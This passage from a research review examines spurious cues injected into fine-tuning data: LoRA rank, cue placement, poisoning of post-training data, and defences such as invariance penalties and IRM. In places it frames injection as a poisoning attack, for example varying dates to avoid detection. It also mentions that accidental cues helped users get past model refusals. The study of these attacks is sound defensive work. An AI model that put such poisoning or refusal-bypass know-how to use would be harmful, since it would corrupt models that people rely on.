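At the 10% dose, a higher rank does not always reduce the gap either. The gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset that Mateos Salles reports, including all six models on film reviews but only one of four on biographies. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's gap stayed close to the ceiling of 10 points at every rank, and a 3-billion-parameter model's gap rose from 4.6 to 8.76.

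### Why would the effect of rank reverse?

Mateos Salles explains the reversal with a simplified model of fine-tuning. A frozen language model turns each text x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the classifier picks the label y whose weights w_y have the largest dot product with it. LoRA adds a correction to the original weights w_y⁽⁰⁾:

w_y = w_y⁽⁰⁾ + U_y v_y

Here U_y has r columns and v_y has r entries. An injected cue shifts the text's representation in a fixed direction ψ by an amount α:

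φ(x with cue) = φ(x) + αψ

A classifier needs only one direction to learn the cue, because the cue changes every text in much the same way, but it needs many to learn what the text means. If LoRA at rank r can use only r directions, even rank 1 is enough to learn the cue, and each increase in rank adds capacity for learning meaning.

On this account, when the dose is light, the cue alone brings the training loss close to its minimum, so the classifier gains little by learning the text's meaning. Extra adapter rank then lets it represent the cue more cleanly. When the dose is heavy, the classifier soon learns all it can from the cue, and the remaining errors push it to learn the text's meaning. A higher-rank adapter has more capacity to learn from those errors.

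Mateos Salles says that this is not a formal proof, and the argument has several weaknesses. The experiments with light and heavy doses both leave half of the cued class without a cue. At either dose, a classifier that uses only the cue can lower its average loss from 0.69, the value for random guessing, to about 0.48. Using the text's meaning could therefore lower the loss much further in both cases. The argument also assumes that one direction is enough for the cue, which makes it hard to see why extra rank would strengthen the shortcut. And if both U_y and v_y can be adjusted during training, their product can be any list of weights even at rank 1. The limit on directions would have to come from the layers inside the network, which the simplified model leaves out.

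Differences in learning speed could explain the same results if higher-rank adapters learn both the cue and the task in fewer steps. A single country name is hard to pick out, so low-rank adapters may not have learned it by the end of training, and a higher rank would widen the gap. When a tenth of the text consists of cues, every adapter would learn them quickly. A higher rank would then mainly help the adapter learn sentiment, which would leave fewer errors that the cue could correct. A single date may act like a heavy dose because strings such as "2014-09-25" are rare in film reviews and easy to detect.

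The results for longer training support this reading. In the smallest model, with heavy date injection, training at rank 1 for ten times as many steps had almost the same effect as raising the rank to 64.

| Training steps | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.14 | 6.97 |
| 5,000 | 6.95 | 4.26 |
| 30,000 | 5.27 | 4.34 |

The advantage of rank 64 falls from 13.2 points to 0.9. Mateos Salles states that all models trained until convergence, but the rank-1 model had clearly not converged after 500 steps. Much of the reversal may therefore result from stopping early. Longer training didn't remove the gap, though, and at rank 64 it made no further difference after 5,000 steps.

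### Position and type of cue

The cue's position made almost no difference. On film reviews, the 335-million-parameter model's gap varied by at most 0.21 points at any given rank and dose, whether the dates were at the beginning, at the end or in random places. An attacker can therefore put the cue wherever it looks most natural, at least with a model that reads the whole text.

The type of token matters at small doses in Mateos Salles and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it doesn't. At rank 1, a single date produced a gap about six times as large as a single country name or HTML tag did. Film reviews often mention countries, and the ones in this dataset already contain HTML line breaks, so these cues are probably less distinctive than a date. The differences are much smaller at rank 64, and they almost disappear there with a 10% dose.

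Varying the dates had little effect on the general pattern. The models relied on the cue regardless of whether Mateos Salles repeated a single date, used a set of 24 historically important ones, or drew from the full range. A poisoner could therefore vary the dates to avoid repeating a suspicious string.

### Is cheaper fine-tuning more vulnerable?

Mateos Salles and colleagues claim that the fewer resources a LoRA setup uses, the more vulnerable the model is to a heavy attack. The film-review results at different ranks support this, at least after short training. Full fine-tuning uses the most resources, so by this claim it should be the safest. The next table compares its gaps on film reviews with those for LoRA at the 10% dose.

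| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 22 million parameters | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Snowflake, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

For the three smaller models, full fine-tuning gives about the same gap as rank-64 LoRA or a somewhat smaller one. For the two larger models, it gives a much bigger gap, exceeding even that of rank-1 LoRA. The claim that training fewer parameters makes a model more vulnerable therefore doesn't extend to full fine-tuning.

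The opposite claim would also be premature, because Mateos Salles doesn't state the dose in the full fine-tuning runs and gives only one figure per model. A large model can also train badly under full fine-tuning if the learning rate is too high, and it would then make many errors on clean text that the cue could correct.

DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, is also vulnerable. With heavy injection on film reviews, its gaps were smaller than LoRA's in all eight comparisons, but mostly by less than two points. At rank 64, for example, the smallest model had a gap of 6.18 points with DoRA and 6.97 with LoRA.

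### Model size

At rank 64 with heavy injection, larger models generally had smaller gaps on film reviews, though this may only reflect a lower ceiling.

Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model breaks the trend. Mateos Salles fine-tuned it for 7,500 steps with dates in half of the positive reviews, again at the 10% dose. Its gap of 12.26 points means it missed at least 49% of the positive reviews without dates. A review without a date was only twice as likely to be negative as positive, so an ideal learner would let the missing date decide only when the text was very ambiguous. Unless nearly half of the positive reviews were that ambiguous, the model either relied far too much on the missing date or trained badly. The result shows that size doesn't guarantee protection, but it is a single figure, reported without the LoRA rank or the accuracy on clean reviews.

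### More training data

More data can weaken an attack even when the cue strength stays the same. At a strength of 90%, going from 5,000 to 7,000 reviews per label adds about 200 conflicting ones, and Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models can learn from a small number of exceptions. A larger dataset also helps the classifier learn sentiment better, so the suffix improves its predictions less.

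Yu and colleagues report that the advantage of causal fine-tuning over standard fine-tuning shrank as the dataset grew and became insignificant near 7,000 reviews per label. Their plots stop at 5,500, where causal fine-tuning was still ahead, so the published results don't show standard fine-tuning catching up. Equal scores also wouldn't mean that either method had stopped using the suffix. Yu and colleagues expect that standard fine-tuning would need more data to catch up at a larger dose, but they didn't test this.

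### Cues in post-training data

After pretraining, developers train large language models to follow instructions and give better answers. An attacker could plant a cue in this post-training data by pairing it with good answers instead of with a class label. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

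The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. In each training set, either 10% or 90% of the examples followed a planted pattern. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models at 10% and then at 90%.

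| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: good answers contain a set word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Document questions: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
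| Document questions: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document questions: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

The cues closest to SSTI, words and dates, changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The models may still have learned these cues, because Shuieh and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether they contained the cue, and a model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly. Words such as "the" and "in" are also hard to avoid in an English solution. One printed example of the date cue uses a question that asks when something happened, so the good answer had to include a date anyway.

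Training on "no answer" did far more damage, especially with SFT, where the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%. Such training is closer to mislabelling than to injecting a cue, because it directly teaches the model to give an unhelpful answer.

DPO lost much less accuracy here, but it may have learned less of the pattern because it trained less. The SFT runs made three passes through the data, while DPO made one, with a learning rate less than a sixth as high.

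Instruction data can also contain accidental cues, such as links between sentence patterns and subject areas. Shaib and colleagues found that these links could help a user get past a model's refusals. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on the dataset containing the links. They didn't test reasoning models.

### Cues in prompts

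Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights. Those examples can contain spurious cues. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that models used such cues and that larger models were more likely to do so. Cues near the end of the prompt had more influence, and a cue in just one example could be enough. High-quality prompts didn't prevent the effect.

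Mateos Salles found no comparable effect in Phi-3.5-vision-instruct, which accepts both pictures and text. The example pictures had patches linked to their classes, and their captions had matching tokens. If the model had learned the link, a patch on the new picture should have helped it choose the right class, but accuracy usually fell. Patches also tended to lower accuracy by up to six points when the examples were clean, so they may simply have been a distraction. The difference from the 2023 result could come from the model, the pictures or the kind of cue.

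More recent text models are still sensitive to irrelevant material in prompts. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for task-irrelevant prompts that steer models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The search needs only the models' outputs and a set of labelled examples for scoring candidate prompts. It finds text that already influences a model, whereas a planted cue works only if the model learns from the examples it is given to link the cue to a label. The evidence that larger models learn such links more readily still comes from tests on models from 2023 or earlier.

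## Why use injection to test domain generalisation?

When a classifier is used in a new domain, the topics, vocabulary and writers may all change at once, and so may how these features correlate with the labels. Injecting a cue isolates the change in correlation. In the suffix benchmark, Yu and colleagues use the same test reviews at every cue strength, so only the suffixes can explain a fall in score.

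*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) similarly distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. Diversity shift is a broader form of covariate shift, in which the texts change but the probability of a label given a text stays the same. In a correlation shift, a hidden variable links the labels to some of the features, and that link changes. Injection tests only for correlation shift, so a classifier that passes may still fail on unfamiliar words.

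### A hidden variable behind text and label

Yu and colleagues explain correlation shift with a hidden variable U that influences both the text x and the label y. The probability of a label given a text is then a sum over the possible values of U:

p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | u, x) p(u | x)

The first factor is the probability of the label given the text and the hidden variable U. Yu and colleagues assume that it is the same in every domain. The second factor is the probability of U given the text, and it changes because U influences the text differently in a new domain. A classifier trained to estimate p(y | x) learns the two factors together, so it still uses the training domain's second factor when it is applied to a new domain.

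For example, let U be the platform a review comes from, with half of the reviews from Amazon and half from Yelp. Take reviews too bland to reveal an opinion, such as "I have been a customer for two years", and suppose that they are positive 80% of the time on Amazon and 20% of the time on Yelp. In training, 90% of the bland reviews containing the string "amazon.xxx" come from Amazon. In the new domain, only 10% do. The probability that a bland review with this string is positive is

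- in training: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- in the new domain: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

"Positive" is the best answer in training but is wrong 74% of the time in the new domain, although neither platform's customers have changed their opinions. A classifier that ignored the string would average over the platforms and give a probability of 0.5 in both domains. Yu and colleagues aim to estimate this average, which they write as p(y | do(x)). It is the probability of the label if someone set the text from outside and so cut its link with U.

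Their illustration has different numbers and doesn't fit the formula so easily. Amazon reviews go from 80% positive in training to 40% in the test data, and Yelp reviews from 20% to 60%. If U is the platform, then p(y | u, x) has changed, but the formula holds it fixed. The illustration works if the platform's name is part of the text and U is something else, such as whether the reviewed item is good. Suppose good items get positive reviews 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, everywhere. Amazon's reviews are then 80% positive if 87.5% of them concern good items, and 40% positive if 37.5% do. The only change is in how likely an item is to be good, given the name "Amazon". So whether the theory applies depends on the choice of hidden variable, which nobody can observe in natural data.

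### What invariance implies

Veitch and colleagues start from the irrelevant property, Z, instead of the hidden variable. Swapping suffixes directly tests whether a classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z. Most properties are harder to swap, so they ask what invariance implies about ordinary data, where each text has only one version.

The answer depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A reviewer who gives a film two stars already has an opinion and writes the review to explain it, so the label causes the text. People vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so in that case the text causes the label.

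The table gives the condition an invariant classifier must meet in each case. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The last column is about transfer to new domains.

| Direction | Source of the correlation between Y and Z | Condition on predictions | Further requirements for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | common cause or selection | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y | none |
| Text causes label | selection only | f(X) ⊥ Z, given Y | purely spurious correlation |
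| Text causes label | common cause only | f(X) ⊥ Z | purely spurious correlation, additive effects |

The condition in the first two rows compares texts with the same true label. For instance, the predictions must have the same distribution for both suffixes within positive reviews and within negative reviews. The condition in the third row compares all texts with one suffix to all texts with the other, regardless of label.

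These conditions conflict whenever Z and the label are correlated. In Veitch and colleagues' suffix data, 30% of the reviews with "xxxxx" are positive, against 70% of those with "yyyyy". A perfect classifier meets the first condition because it labels every positive review positive, whatever the suffix. But it breaks the second because it labels 30% of one group positive and 70% of the other. Equalising these shares would mean mislabelling at least 20% of the reviews, so a researcher who gets the causal direction wrong could reduce a perfect classifier's accuracy to 80% or less. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, penalising the wrong kind of dependence even made a classifier more sensitive to the property it was supposed to ignore.

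A classifier can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition concerns whole groups of texts. If a swap turned some positive predictions negative and an equal number of negative ones positive, the group totals would stay the same.

Researchers also disagree about the causal direction. Yu and colleagues assume that the text causes the label, while Veitch and colleagues assume that the label causes the text in very similar review data. The second assumption seems more natural when the label is a reviewer's own star rating, and the first when an annotator labels a finished text. Yu and colleagues partly avoid the issue by calling their causal graph a scaffold for designing a method, not a literal account of how people write.

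### When invariance carries over

Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant classifier in a new domain, provided that the new domain has the same causal structure and label frequencies as the training data. The hidden common cause may become more or less frequent, and the rule for selecting examples may change.

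The proof is short when the label causes the text. Let t be the part of the text that Z does not influence, which in the suffix experiment is the review without its suffix. An invariant classifier can use only t, and Bayes' rule gives

p(y | t) = p(t | y) p(y) / Σ p(t | y′) p(y′)

where the sum runs over the labels y′. The label frequencies p(y) are the same in both domains by assumption. So is p(t | y), because how people express an opinion doesn't depend on the suffix. The best rule is therefore unchanged, and so is its accuracy, which gives a flat line across the shifted test sets.

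When the text causes the label, a hidden common cause can also change what the rest of the text means. Suppose that book buyers find long reviews helpful and shoe buyers don't. A classifier trained mostly on shoe reviews will fail when book reviews become common, even if it never used the sentiment cue. The theorem rules this out by requiring the two influences to add up:

Y = g(t) + h(U) + noise

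It also requires the correlation to be purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text gives no further information about the label once t and Z are known.

Invariance can also discard useful evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment must ignore the detail that enthusiasm produced, even if such detail is helpful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier has the best worst-case performance if the text contains no evidence of this kind and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

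A suffix with a strength of 90% meets these conditions by construction, because it is unrelated to the rest of the review once the label is fixed, and both suffixes occur with both labels. An experiment can therefore test the theory's definite prediction. The worst-case guarantee doesn't cover one-sided dates, because they occur with only one label in training. Platform names also fit the conditions less well than suffixes, since restaurant and product reviews differ in much more than the name. Veitch and colleagues concede that their approach discards too much when Z is correlated with otherwise unaffected parts of the text.

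### What natural benchmarks can miss

An alternative to injection is to test classifiers on real data from another domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) did this for images with DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each span several domains. It compared nine algorithms under three rules for choosing the final model. Standard training, carefully implemented, did at least as well as the specialised methods. Either the specialised methods don't work, or using the shortcuts they are meant to prevent doesn't lower accuracy on these datasets.

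Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models that score higher on data like their training data also score higher on the new domain. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line and have taken it as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm. Salaudeen and colleagues say the pattern appears because the correlations in these benchmarks don't shift in a harmful way. They call such a benchmark misspecified, since a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the new domain.

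The fine-tuned BERT from the suffix experiment was right on about 98% of aligned reviews and 44% of conflicting ones. An imaginary classifier that ignores the suffix, by comparison, is right on 85% of all reviews.

| Cue strength in the new domain | Fine-tuned BERT | Classifier that ignores the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 85% |
| 80% | 87% | 85% |
| 70% | 82% | 85% |
| 10% | 49% | 85% |

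A benchmark in which the cue strength falls from 90% to 80% would rank BERT first and reward its use of the suffix. The ranking changes only when the cue strength falls below about 76%, so the correlation has to weaken enough but doesn't have to reverse. Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that the correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

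*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the research by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a medical example. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If nearly all the collapsed lungs in the test hospital's images also have tubes, the model will look reliable there but fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

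Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation without any action by the researcher.

Accuracy on the line is an imperfect diagnostic, though. In Yu and colleagues' suffix experiment on Amazon reviews, the eight classifiers' scores at a cue strength of 90% correlate at 0.90 with their scores at 10%, even though the cue reverses. Most of this correlation comes from two weak classifiers that score badly on both tests, one with a frozen BERT and one that uses only BERT's lowest layer. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.21. A benchmark that heavily penalises a shortcut can thus still show accuracy on the line if the models also differ in how well they use the rest of the text. The opposite error is possible too. *Accuracy on the wrong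 line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relationship negative.

Natural data sometimes contain harmful reversals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (2022) reports inverse relationships between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data in a tumour-detection dataset and in four of five others, although a larger earlier study had found none. Averages may also hide these reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for subsets in which higher accuracy on familiar data predicted lower accuracy on the new data. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the examples. Such a search could find small subsets by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for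 subsets this large.

Researchers who know the cue can easily split such averages by whether the cue is matching, absent or misleading. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews. Standard training classified 87.0% of reviews correctly when the name matched the label, 75.9% when no name was added, and 57.4% when the name was misleading. For invariant risk minimisation, the figures were 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1%. The simple average is three points higher for standard training, although it did almost ten points worse on reviews with misleading names.

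### Synthetic shifts in hospital data

An earlier study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021), tested the same methods on both natural and injected shifts. It compared standard training with seven specialised methods on chest X-rays from four sources and on the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients from across the United States. For the patient records, the task was to predict who would die in hospital.

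On the unmodified data, no method consistently beat standard training. The patient records were a poor test because the held-out region, the South, hardly differed from the others. A model trained on other regions had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, and one trained in the South itself had 0.852. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, so 0.5 is chance.

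Zhang and colleagues then added an artificial feature that was a corrupted copy of the label. It matched the label at slightly different rates in the three training regions, but only 10% of the time in the South. The table shows the AUROC in the South.

| Average match in training | Standard training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

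The strongest setting closely resembles the one that Yu and colleagues later used for text, with a cue that falls from 90% to 10%. The specialised methods had a substantial advantage only in this strongest setting, and even the best of them remained below chance there.

The rule for choosing the final model mattered more than the training method. When Zhang and colleagues chose the model using data from a separate group of patients, in which the feature matched the label half the time, the score for standard training in the strongest setting rose from 0.305 to 0.678. A hospital would rarely have such a group, because it wouldn't know which correlation would change.

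Zhang and colleagues also created a correlation by resampling the patients so that men were far more likely than women to die in the training regions, while the reverse was true in the South. The specialised methods showed no consistent advantage here, so any gains they made against the artificial feature did not extend to this shift.

### The dispute over realism

Injection helps with these difficulties because a researcher who plants the cue knows which examples conflict with it, can set its strength low enough to expose a shortcut, and can rebuild the dataset with a new random seed. Yu and colleagues add that hidden causes are usually unobserved once a classifier is in use, so a particular mechanism is difficult to test without a controlled setup.

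The main objection is that "thexxxx" doesn't resemble anything in ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the colour cues in a popular image benchmark as contrived. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that simple signals whose correlation shifts strongly suit many removal methods, while subtle shifts spread over many features may violate the conditions those methods need. A suffix is also a very simple signal, so a method that works against it may still fail on a reviewer's dialect or choice of topics.

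Yu and colleagues reply that they meant to isolate one mechanism, not to represent every real shift. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it limits the conclusion. Their theory concerns a hidden common cause, whereas in the suffix benchmark the label determines which suffix is more likely. They say this mismatch is deliberate. They edit the raw text without reference to their causal graph, so the data don't obey their method's assumptions.

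That answers the objection that they generated the data to suit the theory, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is neutral between methods. Causal fine-tuning looks for unstable cues in BERT's lowest layer, where a suffix on "the" is easy to find. A correlation with sarcasm or formality would probably be harder to find there.

They also explain why they didn't ask a language model to write more natural biased examples. They argue that such data would be expensive and difficult to reproduce, because each random seed and cue strength would need another set of edited texts. It would cost less than they suggest, because a researcher could have each review rewritten once with each cue, save both versions, and choose between them to assemble a dataset of any cue strength. A stronger objection is that rewriting may alter the sentiment along with the cue.

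Reversing the cue by setting its strength to 10% can also be criticised, because it rewards methods that give up accuracy on familiar data to protect against a severe shift that may never happen. Reporting results at several strengths largely answers this objection. In the platform-name experiment, causal fine-tuning scored 0.8 points below standard fine-tuning at a strength of 90% and 11.4 points above it at 10%. The two methods score equally at about 85%, so on this benchmark even a modest weakening of the cue justifies causal fine-tuning. A company still has to judge how likely such a weakening is. Yu and colleagues say that, for high-stakes uses, their approach does not replace collecting data in the environment where the classifier will be used.

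### Do injected and natural tests rank methods alike?

Veitch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for text, comparing two training penalties on injected and natural cues. In three tasks where the label causes the text, the penalty designed for that causal direction worked better. One task used the injected suffixes, one used review sentiment as a misleading clue to product category, and one used negation words in MultiNLI. The agreement between injected and natural cues is encouraging, but it covers only two variants of one method, and the theory had predicted which would work better.

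Larger comparisons are less reassuring about whether rankings under injection hold on unmodified data. In the hospital study, a method that aligns gradients across environments had the highest score against the artificial feature at match rates of 90% and 70%. When predicting eight diagnoses from unmodified X-rays, it had the lowest score of the eight methods (0.794, against 0.862 for standard training). The two tests differ in data type as well as in the kind of shift, so injection may not be the only reason the method's rank changed.

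Bell and colleagues examined 22 methods and found that their rankings often differ between benchmarks. The method that ranked first on Waterbirds in earlier published results came second to last on NICO++. Waterbirds is an artificial benchmark that combines pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds, while NICO++ is a collection of photographs taken in varied settings. By Bell and colleagues' measure K, spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty of Waterbirds (1.32) but little of the difficulty of NICO++ (−0.47). The two benchmarks probably test different abilities, which would explain the difference in ranking without any failure of artificial data.

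Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree most with others that have a similar K. The suffix benchmark clearly meets the first requirement. The methods' scores at a strength of 10% differ enough to meet the second, but nobody has reported whether the benchmark meets the third.

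Among the benchmarks they did test for agreement, the natural ones were not always better. CivilComments and the constructed Waterbirds did reasonably well, but MultiNLI did not, although its spurious correlations arose naturally. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) similarly found that natural question-answering test sets differed widely in how well they reflected models' known reliance on shortcuts.

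The best method can change even between similar tests. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and the two have the same K, but a different method performs best on each. On Yu and colleagues' suffix benchmark, weight averaging outperformed causal fine-tuning at a strength of 10%, but it did worse than causal fine-tuning on their test with platform names.

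The kind of shift matters too. In *OoD Bench*, Ye (2022) divided image benchmarks into those dominated by diversity shift and those dominated by correlation shift, and found that algorithms with strengths on one showed limitations on the other. In *ODP Bench*, Yu (2025) found that most methods for predicting an image model's performance after a shift did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Those corruptions aren't cues tied to a label, so this result is only indirect evidence about injection.

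Bell and colleagues advise choosing the method that performs best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the real problem. Injection could make this easier, because K rose when they strengthened the correlation in two image datasets. A researcher could estimate K for a company's reviews, then adjust the strength of an injected cue's correlation until the benchmark's K matched. To make that estimate, someone would still have to identify the suspected cue in the real reviews and label the examples that contain it.

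## Which training methods resist the attack?

Training methods that resist an injected cue differ mainly in what the defender has to know. Some need a record of which cue each training text contains. Others need several datasets that differ in the cue's strength. The rest need neither, but depend on stronger assumptions about how models learn cues.

### When the defender knows the cue

Veitch and colleagues fine-tune BERT with an extra term in the loss:

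total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how much the classifier's predictions differ between texts with one suffix and texts with the other, and λ sets the penalty's weight. It has two versions, one for each condition that counterfactual invariance can imply. The conditional penalty compares the predictions for the two suffixes separately within each label and adds the results, while the marginal penalty ignores the labels. The conditional one is right for the suffix data, where the label causes the text.

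Both penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Let A and B be two groups of predictions, and let k be a similarity score that is 1 for identical predictions and approaches 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = (average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B)

If the groups have the same distribution, predictions in A are as similar to those in B as to each other, so the distance is zero. If the groups have the same average but different spreads, the distance is still above zero, so a classifier can't avoid the penalty just by matching the averages.

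The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when the suffixes are swapped. The conditional penalty cut it to 1.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The gap in accuracy between aligned and conflicting reviews can't exceed the flip rate, so accuracy with this penalty could fall by at most 1.1 points if the cue strength went from 90% to 10%. The marginal penalty cut the flip rate to 2.8% at best, and making it strong enough to work well severely lowered ordinary accuracy.

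That is far better than the results of standard fine-tuning in the other suffix experiments, but this cue was weaker, equivalent to a strength of 70%. A stronger cue also makes the penalty harder to estimate, because conflicting texts are rarer. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 reviews, with about 154 conflicting ones for each label. At a cue strength of 90%, a batch of 32 would have fewer than two for each label.

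To use the penalties, a defender must know which cue each training text has, but doesn't need a second version of the text with the cue changed. This helps mainly when the cue is a property such as tone, which is hard to edit, because a defender could just delete a suffix.

### Reweighting the groups

A simpler way to use the same knowledge is to give rare groups more weight. In the suffix benchmark, the suffix no longer predicts the label if each conflicting review counts nine times as much as an aligned one. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adapts to the model's errors instead. It minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

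minimise over classifiers [ maximum over groups g of (average loss in g) ]

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with photographs suggest that extra weight stops helping once a large network has memorised the conflicting examples. Weighting also can't balance the groups when dates occur only in positive reviews, because there are no dated negative reviews to give more weight to. The conditional penalty could still push dated and undated positive reviews towards the same predictions, unless every positive review has a date.

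Most methods of this type need a group label for every example, as did all but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. That study considered only one cue at a time. The expressions that *UNMASK* produces can serve as group labels once a person or program has found the cue.

Other methods guess the groups from a model's behaviour. One approach, just train twice (JTT), gives more weight to examples that an initial model gets wrong. In the suffix benchmark, many of these would be conflicting reviews, but some would be ambiguous or mislabelled. Researchers also have to stop training the initial model early, before it memorises the exceptions, and they usually use group labels to choose the stopping point.

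Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses a fully trained model and so does not have to choose when to stop training. If the model has memorised the conflicting examples by their accidental details, a small change to the input should flip its predictions on them more often than on other examples. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on misleading backgrounds, standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 80.8% with the guessed groups and 85.8% with the true groups. The guessed groups therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement possible with the true groups, although this test used images rather than text.

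*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and Ren, 2025) uses the observation that examples affected by a spurious feature tend to be widely scattered in the model's internal representation. The paper reports worst-group accuracy gains of more than 20% over standard training on image and text benchmarks. It is an open question whether reviews with an injected suffix would scatter this way, since a fixed suffix could just as easily pull them together.

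### When there are several training environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't need to know the cue, but it needs at least two training environments in which the cue's strength differs. Let Φ turn a text into features, let w turn the features into a prediction, and let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. IRM aims to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier for Φ in every environment

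A cue whose strength varies fails this condition, because each environment favours a different w. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the classifier's scores directly, and w is a number that multiplies them. The derivative shows whether the loss in an environment would fall if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero if the classifier is neither overconfident nor underconfident there.

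Suppose an injected word matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only this word, and always assigns its prediction a probability of 80%, is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The derivatives are 0.139 and −0.139. With λ set to 100, the penalty is 3.84 and the total loss is 1.00. Another classifier ignores the word and classifies every text correctly, but 20% of the training labels are wrong in each environment. Its total loss is also 1.00, but its penalty is zero, so IRM strongly favors it over the first classifier.

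Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table shows accuracy on the reversed test sets, with standard training first and IRM second.

| Source of the correlation | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the cue | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
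| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection of examples | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM improved accuracy in all nine cases, but its large gains for label-generated cues are due in large part to the corrupted labels. In a separate search over settings, standard training on news articles scored 80.7% with clean labels, while IRM with λ at 100 scored 73.3%. With 20% of the labels corrupted, standard training scored 41.0% and IRM 80.2%. For books and films, IRM was ahead by 26 and 17 points even with clean labels.

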